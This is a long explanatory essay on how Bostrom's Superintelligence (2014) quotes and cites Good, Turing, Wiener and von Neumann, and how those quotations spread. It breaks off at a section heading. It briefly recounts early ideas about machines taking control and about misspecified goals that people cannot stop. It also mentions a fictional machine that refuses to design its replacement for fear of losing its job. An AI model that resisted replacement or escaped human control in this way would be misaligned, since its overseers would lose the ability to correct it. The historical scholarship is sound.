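# How Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence (2014) presented Good, Turing and early AI, and how its account was passed on

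## What is Superintelligence, and who are the early figures in its first chapter?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is a book about what might happen if people built machines much more intelligent than themselves, and how they could keep such machines under control. The first chapter includes a few pages of history, in which Bostrom quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Bostrom also writes that the founders of AI research mostly gave no thought to the dangers of their project.

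Good, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener appear in many later books and articles on the dangers of AI, often in the same few sentences. People commonly believe that the later writers found those sentences in Bostrom's book. That could be true for one of the three men and false for another, so each needs a separate check.

### The book and its thesis

Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher who also lists a background in theoretical physics, computational neuroscience, logic and AI on his home page. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and he was its director when he wrote *Superintelligence*. Philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists worked there on large questions about humanity's future. By its own account, the institute began as a three-year project and closed on 16 April 2024 after growing friction with the university's philosophy faculty.

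Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* in Britain in July 2014, when the Oxford Martin School (2014), a research school at the University of Oxford, announced it. The American edition followed in September; NetGalley, a site where publishers share advance copies, lists it for 3 September. A paperback came out in 2016. Chapter 1 fills 21 pages in the hardback, according to the contents list at the bookseller Better World Books, and 25 in the paperback, according to the one at Obálky knih, a Czech catalogue of book covers and contents pages. A page number in a later citation can therefore show which edition the writer used.

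In the preface, Bostrom argues that humans dominate the planet because of a modest advantage in general intelligence, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines came to surpass humans in general intelligence, the fate of humanity would likewise depend on what the machines did. Because people build the machines, they could in principle build a superintelligence that protected human values. But controlling a superintelligence looks difficult, and there would probably be only one chance, because an unfriendly one would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

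Bostrom adds that none of this depends on a breakthrough being close. Most of the book is about what happens after machines reach the human level. In a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) found that the book falls roughly into the three parts of its subtitle: *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good's term from 1965 was *ultraintelligent machine*, which he defined as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Bostrom remarks in an endnote to chapter 2 that the two definitions are very similar. Good's is slightly stricter, since it has "all" where Bostrom's has "virtually all".

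*Intelligence explosion* is also Good's term. The reasoning goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than any human could, and the better machine can design a still better one.

The outcome is a runaway improvement that leaves human intelligence far behind. In chapter 4, Bostrom considers how fast this would happen. He treats the rate of improvement as the effort and skill that go into improving the system, divided by how hard the system is to improve.

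An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The magazine *Asterisk* credits the concept to the Future of Humanity Institute, introducing Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* as the story of the centre "that brought us the concept". But the institute's own list of papers marks Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risks as "pre-FHI". The term is much younger than Good's 1965 article, so when Bostrom writes in chapter 1 that an intelligence explosion would carry "major existential risks", he is applying his own later concept to Good's idea.

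### What happens in chapter 1

The chapter's title is "Past developments and present capabilities", and it has five parts.

"Growth modes and big history" is mostly economics. Bostrom uses the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies, and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The first transition made growth about 246 times faster and the second about 144 times. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives sixteen days, so another transition of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks, the figure Bostrom gives. He then warns readers not to rely on this calculation, drops the word "singularity" as too muddled to be useful, and promises stronger reasons for taking machine intelligence seriously.

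"Great expectations" is the part that discusses the precursors, meaning early writers whom later authors cite as having foreseen machine superintelligence or its dangers. Bostrom first observes that people have expected machines with human-level general intelligence since the 1940s. They usually predicted that such machines were about twenty years away, and the expected date has receded by a year every year. He then argues that machine intelligence would go on to exceed the human level. Good's passage follows, and then two paragraphs on the *AI pioneers*, Bostrom's name for the founders of AI research, in which he claims that they ignored the risks.

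In "Seasons of hope and despair" Bostrom tells the history of AI as a field, starting in the summer of 1956, when ten scientists met at Dartmouth College for a six-week workshop. Early programs did well on small demonstration problems but failed on larger ones, partly because the number of possibilities to check grew too quickly. Bostrom's example is a program that looks for a proof by trying every possible sequence in a system with five axioms and one rule of inference. Finding a five-line proof this way means checking 5⁵ = 3,125 sequences, while a fifty-line proof means checking 5⁵⁰, or about 8.9 × 10³⁴, which no supercomputer could do. Such disappointments led to two "AI winters", periods of reduced funding and interest that began in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s. Neural networks and genetic algorithms helped to end the second.

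"State of the art" surveys what AI could do in the early 2010s and has aged the most. Bostrom rates the best Go programs as very strong amateurs and guesses that they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

The last part, "Opinions about the future of machine intelligence", covers four polls with 170 respondents between them. The combined median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Bostrom thought the respondents had put too little probability on late dates. He concluded from the polls only that the topic deserves "a closer look".

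The chapter as a whole is meant, roughly, to persuade a sceptical reader to keep going. Good's passage and the verdict on the pioneers take up about one of the chapter's 25 pages in the paperback, spread over pages 5 and 6. The workshop proposal and a joke by one of its organisers bring the total to perhaps two. Very little later in the book depends on these pages. The argument in chapter 4 about the speed of an intelligence explosion, for example, would be the same if Good had never written his article. It seems fair to read the history as a deliberately short introduction to that argument, not as an attempt at a full account of what people thought in the 1950s and 1960s.

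### The people

Eight early figures matter here. Bostrom names only four of them in the running text of chapter 1:

- I. J. Good was a British mathematician and the chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He moved to Virginia Tech in 1967 as a professor of statistics, as James Barrat recounts in a book extract at Gizmodo. His text is the 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine".
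- Alan Turing was a founder of computer science. In the text of chapter 1 he is only the head of Good's wartime team. Writers on AI risk remember him for a 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which Bostrom cites in chapter 2, and for a talk of 1951 in which he expected machines to take control at some stage.
- John McCarthy was the main organiser of the Dartmouth workshop and one of the authors of its funding proposal, which dates from 1955. Bostrom also quotes his later description of the early years as the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era.
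- Marvin Minsky, another Dartmouth founder, has two roles. In a book of 1967 he predicted that a generation would be enough to solve most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 1984 he was writing about the dangers.

The other four are in the endnotes, at the back of the book:

- Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His text is "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a paper of 1960. It began as a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in late 1959, according to the newsletter Pessimists Archive.
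- John von Neumann, a mathematician and computer pioneer, is present through one remark about accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity". He made it in conversation, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam printed it in 1958, after von Neumann's death.
- Herbert Simon was an economist and one of the first AI researchers. He wrote in a book of 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years.
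- Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, talked about his worries over superintelligent AI in an interview that Pamela McCorduck described in her 1979 history of the field.

In note 11, Bostrom lists three of the eight (Wiener, Fredkin and Minsky) and two later articles by Good as exceptions to his claim that the pioneers ignored risk. A reader who skips the endnotes sees the claim without the exceptions, and the preface does little to encourage people to read the notes, since one of its own endnotes warns that not all of them contain useful information.

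### How a short passage can stand in for the originals

A *secondary source* is a later work through which a reader meets an earlier text. Bostrom's chapter is a secondary source for Good. His readers meet von Neumann and Fredkin at third hand, because Bostrom himself relies on Ulam and McCorduck for them. A *compilation* gathers quotations or references from several precursors. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, an online timeline of early ideas and arguments, is a clear example. Note 11 works as a very small one, because anyone who copies its references can cite four people without opening any of their writings.

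Most readers of a popular book will never look up a 1965 article it quotes. They base their beliefs about the article on the sentences the book's author chose and the comments around them. *Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller, so Bostrom's choices reached a lot of people.

Small changes appear as people repeat Good's passage. One reader's online notes on the book, dated November 2016, have only the passage under the heading "Great expectations", without Good's name or the paragraphs about the pioneers. Someone reading the notes would think the words were Bostrom's.

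Translation can have a similar effect. The publisher's free sample of the Swedish edition, Bostrom's *Superintelligens* (2019), skips the economics and opens at "Great expectations", so the precursors are almost the first thing a browsing reader sees. A few pages later, the translation changes the meaning of McCarthy's joke. In the English edition he looks back on the early period and calls it the "Look, Ma, no hands!" era, but the Swedish edition presents the line as a motto that guided the researchers at the time, which a Swedish reader could repeat in good faith.

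None of this proves that people usually found Good's words through Bostrom's book. Some of its first readers cared about other things. Katja Grace (2014), who led a weekly online *Superintelligence Reading Group*, recommended the opening part of chapter 1 as background for thinking about large economic transitions. Good's words were also available elsewhere. A 2017 class page at Roanoke College quotes his line about the last invention, which the students credit to Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published a year before Bostrom's book. They also quote a sentence that is not in Bostrom's chapter, in which Good says that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and which gives a rather different impression of him.

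Even writers who were clearly responding to Bostrom could draw on other material. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) criticised him in a lecture at Gresham College in London, and put Turing's 1951 warning next to Good's passage. Wilks could have found Good's passage in chapter 1, but Turing's warning is not in that chapter's text or endnotes.

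## How does the chapter present I. J. Good?

Bostrom leads up to Good by comparing the development of machine intelligence to a train journey. He writes that human-level intelligence is not the last stop, however many stops come before it. He places superhuman intelligence at the next stop, only a little further on, and thinks the train will probably run straight through "Humanville Station".

Bostrom introduces Good in a single sentence, as Turing's wartime chief statistician, who "might have been the first" to set out the essentials of this scenario. Bostrom calls Good's 1965 passage "oft-quoted" and prints three sentences of it (89 words) on page 4 of the hardback and page 5 of the paperback.

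The link with Turing gives Good some authority with readers who have never heard of him. It could also lead them to think that the idea came out of the code-breaking work, though there is little evidence for that. Barrat reports in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the extract from *Our Final Invention*, that Good and Turing talked about intelligent machines and an automatic chess player during the war. But Good told an interviewer in 1996 that studying artificial neural networks, computing systems loosely modelled on brain cells, had moved him to write the article.

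Bostrom calls the passage "oft-quoted", acknowledging that it was already in circulation, so a later writer could quote it without having seen his book.

### What the passage does for the argument

Good's passage gives a reason to believe what the train metaphor only illustrates: if machines can design better machines, there is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the human level.

The fit isn't perfect, though, because Good starts from a machine already far beyond every human, while Bostrom's train is only just reaching the human level. The quoted sentences don't explain how a machine gets from one to the other. Bostrom leaves out Good's answer, which comes two paragraphs later. Good thinks that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence at all, twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

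After the quotation, Bostrom writes that it may seem obvious now that an intelligence explosion would carry existential risks, and that people should examine the prospect very seriously even if its probability were only moderately small. He then contrasts Good with the AI pioneers, who expected human-level machines soon but mostly never considered what would come after them, as though, he writes, their "speculation muscle" had worn itself out. So the chapter also uses Good to show that someone at the time could think beyond human-level machines.

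### The quotation compared with page 33

Bostrom's endnote cites page 33 of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). A new section, "Ultraintelligent Machines and Their Value", begins on that page, and the quotation starts with the section's first word, so Bostrom cuts nothing just before it.

Bostrom quotes Good's text word for word except for one omission. After "left far behind", Good cites items 22, 34 and 44 of his reference list in brackets, and Bostrom removes this citation without an ellipsis.

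Omitting references from a quotation usually does no harm, but these three were all to Good's own earlier writings, from 1951, 1959 and 1962. Good was telling his readers that he had made the point before. Without the references, 1965 looks like the year he thought of it.

The quotation ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In the next sentence, Good remarks that it is curious how seldom people make this point outside science fiction, and he adds that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He then gives the example of B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer, who had said on television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good took the remark as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the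 intelligence explosion.

Bostrom goes on to claim almost exactly this about the AI pioneers. It's a little odd that he didn't quote a few more lines, which would have supported the claim with a witness from the period.

Other writers have cut or copied the passage differently. The differences work as textual markers, which can help to show where a later writer found it:

- The bracket with the three reference numbers. Anyone who prints it had Good's article or a full copy of it.
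- Dots after "left far behind". Bostrom has none. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* is a review of his book and does have them, so the reviewer or an editor probably used another copy of the passage.
- A fourth sentence about the twentieth century. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quoted Good in his 1993 essay on the "singularity". In the version titled *Technological Singularity*, the quotation jumps from page 33 to Good's conclusions, some 45 pages later, for a forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the century. Dots mark the jump. Nothing marks the end of the added sentence, where Good had gone on to give his reason.
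- A doubled word. A reprint of Vinge's essay under its longer title, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, has "any any man" in the first sentence.
- The place where the quotation stops. Some writers end at "need ever make" and lose the condition about docility.

Bostrom's version of the quotation has no distinctive feature. Vinge had left out the same text without an ellipsis two decades earlier, and anyone tidying the passage might do so independently. The wording can therefore show that a writer did *not* copy from Bostrom, for example if the bracket is still there, but it can hardly ever show that a writer did. For the same reason, the quotation alone cannot settle whether Bostrom worked from page 33 of Good's paper or from somebody else's copy.

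### What the rest of the article is about

Good opens his article with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The next sentence, like most of the article, is about what people need to understand to design one. The section containing the famous passage takes up about four of the nearly fifty pages before the appendix.

The longest part is a theory of memory and meaning in the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons acting together. Good added smaller groups, "subassemblies", which several assemblies can share. The more subassemblies two assemblies share, the more easily one memory calls up the other. Good hoped that a machine built this way could learn what words mean from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so that its designers would not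 have to solve every problem of semantics first.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be a very large artificial neural network, with many parts working at once and perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. An ordinary computer would assist it. He did not give a detailed design, and he speculated without apology.

Good also tried to estimate the machine's monetary value. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more, so Good suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £10¹⁷. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely or might make it redundant. In the same paragraph he asked whether a machine could feel pain, and whether it would be right to dismantle one that had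 become obsolete. He thought people would fear and respect such machines, and perhaps even love them.

Anyone who knows only Bostrom's three sentences will miss Good's hope, most of his worry, and the forecast that Vinge added. Good expected the machine before 2000, which makes him an optimist of the kind Bostrom describes a page earlier, where the endnote quotes Simon and Minsky. But chapter 1 presents him as the person who saw further than the optimists.

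### Barrat on what people leave out

Barrat complains that the opening sentence about survival and the condition about docility "almost always get left out" when people quote Good. He shows this by printing the passage first without its ending and then with it.

Half of the complaint applies to Bostrom. He keeps the condition, which suits a book about control, but he doesn't mention the opening sentence. As a result, Good comes across as someone who simply noticed a danger, although in the article he wanted people to build the machine, and soon. Readers who found the paper in Virginia Tech's online archive would have got the opposite impression. The abstract there, for a 2005 reprint, is just the opening of the introduction, so it begins with human survival and doesn't mention an intelligence explosion.

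Barrat also points out how strange the condition is. Good relies on the machine to tell people how to control it, rather than assuming they will know. That seems circular, because the advice is useful only if the machine is already docile enough to give it honestly. Good doesn't discuss this difficulty, and Bostrom doesn't comment on the clause in chapter 1.

According to Barrat, Good later changed his mind. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, kept a copy and gave it to Barrat. In it Good quoted his opening sentence about survival and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to stop, and he compared people to lemmings.

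Barrat quotes the words directly, so there is little reason to doubt them, although the story rests on a single unpublished document. He is less convincing when he treats the note as a complete turnaround. Barrat had always grouped Good with the optimists, but Good had written in 1965 about the human race becoming redundant, and had used a stronger word some years earlier. By 1998 Good seems to have changed his mind about which outcome was more likely, but he had known about the bad one for forty years.

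### Who first described an intelligence explosion?

Bostrom writes only that Good "might have been the first", but others are less careful. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, credits Good's 1965 article with originating the idea.

Good's own earlier work rules out that date. On 17 December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM research laboratory, mostly about the perceptron, an early neural network designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. IBM issued the text the following June as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Near the end, Good imagines a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. At that point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer need to work. He says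 the result could be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handle things, so people must give them the aim of serving humans.

Good then makes a point about speed that is missing from the 1965 passage. He argues that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to a critical size, so there would be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many excellent ones. He therefore favours work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

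The lecture mainly lacks the later vocabulary. Good had not yet coined "ultraintelligent machine" or "intelligence explosion", and he gave no formal definition like the one that makes the later passage so easy to quote. He was blunter about the danger in 1958 than in 1965. In note 11, Bostrom says Good wrote about the risks "by 1970", which is literally true but would not lead anyone to look as far back as 1958.

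The lecture also shows that Barrat's chronology is wrong. He writes that IBM asked Good to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, and that the idea of an intelligence explosion originated in Good's talks two years later. But Good had described both the perceptron and the intelligence explosion to an IBM audience by the end of 1958.

The trail may go back further, because the earliest item in the missing bracket is Good's two-page *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951). He cites only the second page, so he apparently had a particular remark in mind.

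Von Neumann has the best rival claim. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) quotes lectures he gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949, in which he asked how complicated an automaton, a self-operating machine, has to be to build others as complicated as itself. He said that below a certain critical size, each automaton can only produce simpler ones, and the process runs down. Above that size, the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others that are more complex and "of higher potentialities than itself".

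lukeprog, the username of the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, judges that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. That seems right. But von Neumann was talking about complexity, and in the quoted passage he does not compare the automata with people or ask what would happen to anyone.

| | Von Neumann, 1949 | Good, 1959 | Good, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machines produce | More complex automata | Better machines | Better machines |
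| When it takes off | Above a critical size | When a machine is "good enough" | When a machine far surpasses every human |
| Name for the process | "Explosive" synthesis | "Explosion" | "Intelligence explosion" |
| Effect on people | None mentioned | No need to work; Utopia or extermination | Human intelligence left far behind; perhaps redundancy |
| Safeguard | None mentioned | Give the machines the aim of serving people | A machine docile enough to explain how to control it |

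Good and von Neumann both used the words "critical size" and spoke of an explosion. Good might have picked this up from von Neumann, whose work on automata is in the lecture's reference list. But it is at least as likely that both were thinking of nuclear chain reactions, which would have been a natural comparison for scientists at the time.

Older writers also had parts of the idea. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler warned that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", but in his account people improve the machines. Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, but he didn't say they would do it by designing their successors.

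Bostrom's "might have been" is fairly well supported. Of these writers, Good was the first to make the whole argument: machines design better machines, the process runs away, and humanity's future depends on the machines' goals. But he had made it by 1958, about seven years before the passage that made him famous. If the 1951 review contains even a rough version, he was only two years behind von Neumann's lectures. Bostrom could easily have learned of the 1959 text, since Muehlhauser had quoted it in his timeline and Bostrom thanks him for detailed comments on the book.

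### Good elsewhere in the book

In the first endnote to chapter 2, Bostrom compares his definition of superintelligence with several others, including Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He first notes that his definition resembles those in two of his earlier papers, from 2003 and 2006. He also compares it with that of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Good's definition comes last, as a parallel, and Bostrom does not name it as the source of his own.

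In a later note in the same chapter, Bostrom credits the idea of an AI that repeatedly improves itself to Good's article and a 2007 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The credit to Good is fair, although his three famous sentences are about a machine designing *other* machines. In the paragraph after them, Good considers a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its replacement for fear of losing its job. He replies that the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition".

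Good's other appearance is less flattering. In chapter 1 Bostrom writes that people once supposed, "perhaps not unreasonably", that a computer would need a high degree of general intelligence to play chess at grandmaster level. The endnote quotes Good, who wrote in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultraintelligence. It also quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who guessed in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone would be a general intelligence and might get bored with chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, with a method that worked only for chess.

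Good had made a better guess about chess in 1965, but Bostrom quotes only the later one. He wrote in 1965 that much of the imagination in chess "can be reduced to routine", and that a program might sometimes beat a grandmaster just by using a stored opening trap, which would be a hollow victory. To prevent that, Good suggested shuffling the pieces on the back row before each game, which gives 1,440 essentially different starting positions. Bostrom's paragraph about chess doesn't name Good, so a reader has to turn to the back of the book to learn that he was one of those who guessed wrong.

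## Where do Turing, Wiener and von Neumann appear in the book?

Bostrom names Alan Turing once in the main text of chapter 1, as the head of Good's wartime code-breaking team, and does not quote him there. Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann appear only in the chapter's endnotes. Anyone who remembers reading Turing's warning next to Good's passage probably read it somewhere else.

### Turing as a designer

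Turing has a larger part in chapter 2, on ways people might build a superintelligence. Bostrom quotes two passages from page 456 of Turing's 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", and takes from it the idea of a "child machine". The paper is more famous for the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers.

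Turing doubted that anyone needed to program an adult mind directly. He suggested writing a simpler program, more like the mind of a child, and educating it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so the work would go in rounds:

1. Build a child machine.
2. Teach it and see how well it learns.
3. Change the design, teach the new machine, and compare the two.
4. Keep the better one and start again.

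Turing compared this to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped his method would be faster than evolution, which relies on chance mutations, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that would fix it.

Bostrom thinks any machine with general intelligence would need the ability to learn as a core part of its design, and he uses Turing to show that this idea isn't new. He then considers a related argument by later writers that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to do it much more efficiently. He isn't very impressed, because by his estimate, re-running the evolution of nervous systems within a year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest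 supercomputer of September 2013 managed about 3.4 × 10¹⁶. A search aimed directly at intelligence would need far less, but he can't say whether the saving is a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵. Turing may have been right that people can beat evolution, but we can't infer much from this about when they will.

A few pages later, Bostrom describes a "seed AI" as a variation on the child machine. He takes Turing's machine to have a more or less fixed design and to develop by accumulating knowledge. A seed AI (the term is Eliezer Yudkowsky's) can also repeatedly improve its own design.

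The main difference is that a person does the redesigning in Turing's procedure, while a seed AI redesigns itself. This is a fairly small step, and Turing had partly taken it earlier in the 1950 paper, where he wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. Bostrom is therefore right to hedge when he writes that Turing "seems to have envisaged" a fixed design.

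In this part of the book, Bostrom takes a method for building intelligent machines from Turing and adds the danger himself. This is fair to the 1950 paper, which mentions the fear of thinking machines only as one objection to Turing's view, made by people who hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. Turing thought this objection too weak to need refuting and suggested that these people needed consolation. lukeprog leaves the paper out of his timeline of ideas about AI risk on the grounds that it concerns only the possibility of AI.

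### The two warnings of 1951

Turing did discuss the danger a year later, in two separate talks, both on BBC radio.

*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. A guest spoke and a panel discussed the talk. The regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton, who had both worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre.

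Turing questioned the common belief that nobody can make a machine think for them. He described a machine that would learn from experience under a teacher, much like the child machine. He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible, and asked what would follow. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, Turing wrote that they would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Two of his reasons were that the machines would not die and that they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other.

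lukeprog's quotation ends in dots just after "take control". Turing's sentence went on to mention *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's novel of 1872, in which a people has destroyed its machines for fear that they would take over.

The other talk was "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast in May 1951. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and he asked where that would leave them. Even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. He compared this to the possibility that pigs or rats might overtake humanity, which he said nobody worries about because it would take millions of years. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand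 years.

The two talks address different questions, so their claims about speed don't conflict. In the first, Turing expects thinking machines to surpass people quickly once they exist. In the second, he guesses how long it will be before machines overtake people.

Neither talk appears in the text of chapter 1 or in the notes to chapters 1 and 2. The only work by Turing that Bostrom cites there is the 1950 paper. He had probably come across the first talk, since lukeprog, who commented on the manuscript, had quoted it in a timeline that cites *Superintelligence* as a forthcoming book.

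It is reasonable to prefer Good, though, because Bostrom wants an argument at this point in the chapter and Good's passage has one. Turing predicts that machines will overtake people but only sketches how.

### Wiener in note 11

Wiener appears in note 11, on page 262 of the hardback. Bostrom begins the note by calling him "one exception" to his claim about the AI pioneers and saying that he "did have some qualms". He then quotes one long sentence from Wiener's 1960 paper before moving on to other names.

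The sentence is about a machine that people use for their own purposes but cannot effectively interfere with once it has started. It acts so fast and irrevocably that they don't have the information to step in before it finishes. Wiener writes that they then need to be certain the goal they have given it is the one they truly want, "and not merely a colourful imitation of it".

This is close to the central problem of the book. The machine in Wiener's sentence does what its makers told it to do, but they told it the wrong thing and can no longer stop it. It can do harm without hating anyone or rebelling. Bostrom spends several chapters on how to give a superintelligence the right goals.

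Bostrom makes a similar point in the main text of chapter 1, without mentioning Wiener. In a box about the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, he describes an automated program that was selling a large number of futures contracts at a rate that depended on trading volume. Other programs passed the contracts back and forth among themselves. The selling program treated the extra volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, so it sold faster while prices fell. An automatic stop halted trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

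One of Bostrom's lessons is that a program will keep following a sensible-looking instruction after the assumption behind it has failed. Another is that some safeguards must be automatic, because events can move too fast for people to respond. Wiener had covered most of this fifty years earlier, so the main text presents much of his idea without naming him.

"Some qualms" understates what Wiener was saying at the time. According to Pessimists Archive, he opened the 1959 talk behind his paper with Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule people. This had not happened, but Wiener thought the situation had changed because machines had advanced so much and so quickly. He said that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience "do not go together", and gave the philosopher slaves of ancient Greece as an example. As machines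 became more capable, he said, the "catastrophe foreseen by Butler" was coming nearer.

The newspapers took this seriously and treated Wiener as a better-educated Butler. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what people have put in. Samuel also appears in chapter 1, in a table of game-playing programs. Bostrom lists Samuel's checkers program there as the first to learn to play a game better than its creator, which is a little hard to reconcile with Samuel's reply. He doesn't mention the dispute with Wiener there.

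Wiener had been making the argument for at least a decade. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him for an article on what the "ultimate machine age" would be like. According to Pessimists Archive, he wrote that machines will do what people ask them to do and "not what we ought to ask them to do", and compared the machines to the genies of old fables. He also feared mass unemployment, and automated weapons that would win on points while sacrificing everything their owners cared about. The editor rejected two drafts, then asked for the first one back so that he could combine them. Wiener declined, and the article did not appear.

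The 1960 sentence therefore fairly represents Wiener's thinking about badly chosen purposes, but it omits his fear that intelligent machines would not stay obedient. That fear is closer to what most people mean by a machine takeover.

The spelling may also help trace copies. Note 11 has "colourful", although Wiener was an American writing in an American journal, *Science*, and Bostrom's book uses American spelling nearly everywhere. Somebody probably added the "u" while copying the sentence. A later American writer who keeps the "u" may have used note 11, though they could also have used another copy with British spelling.

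### Von Neumann in note 2

Von Neumann's remark about a "singularity" is in the second endnote to chapter 1. The note accompanies Bostrom's calculation that the world would be about 34 times richer by 2100 if the economy kept growing as it had over the previous fifty years. In the note, he adds that such growth might suggest one idea of a coming singularity, and quotes Ulam's account of the conversation. Ulam wrote that technology and ways of life were changing faster and faster, and that history seemed to be approaching a point beyond which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

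The quotation is weak evidence of what von Neumann thought about intelligent machines, since it doesn't mention any. "Singularity" may not have been his word, because Ulam was summarising a conversation with him. Von Neumann's 1949 lectures on "explosive" automata would have suited the chapter better.

The quotation in the note also has a small error. It begins "Our conversation", but Ulam wrote "One conversation", and Vernor Vinge quoted him that way in 1993. A later writer who has "Our" may well have copied Bostrom's note, or whatever copy Bostrom used.

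In the main text of chapter 2, Bostrom uses von Neumann and Turing as a measure of genius, asking how fast AI research would go if the average person were their equal. In chapter 5, he discusses whether a project with an overwhelming technological lead would use it to take control of the world, and compares such a project to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. He names von Neumann as one of the prominent people who wanted to launch or threaten a first strike on the Soviet Union. He qualifies this in an endnote, suggesting that von Neumann may have exaggerated his views to impress anti-communist officials.

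### Who appears where

The page numbers are those of the 2014 hardback.

| Figure | Place | Text cited | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chapter 1, p. 4 and note 10 | Article of 1965 | Perhaps the first to describe an intelligence explosion |
| Turing | Chapter 1, p. 4 | None | Head of Good's wartime team |
| Turing | Chapter 2, pp. 23 and 29, notes 3 and 4 | Paper of 1950 | Inventor of the child machine |
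| Turing and von Neumann | Chapter 2, p. 44 | None | Measures of genius |
| Wiener | Chapter 1, note 11, p. 262 | Paper of 1960 | Exception to the claim that the pioneers ignored risk |
| Von Neumann | Chapter 1, note 2, p. 261 | Ulam's article of 1958 | Source of an early idea of a "singularity" |
| Von Neumann | Chapter 5, p. 87 and note 34, p. 277 | An account of 1957 | Supporter of a nuclear first strike |
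| Butler | Not in chapter 1, its notes or the index | None | None |

Butler is absent partly because the book doesn't use more of Turing and Wiener. Turing mentioned him in the first of the 1951 talks and Wiener opened with him in 1959, so a chapter that used more of either man would probably have had to explain who Butler was. Butler's remedy would also have stood out in a book about controlling machines. In the 1863 article that lukeprog quotes, he calls for "war to the death" against machines and wants every one of them destroyed.

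### Why the warnings are in the notes

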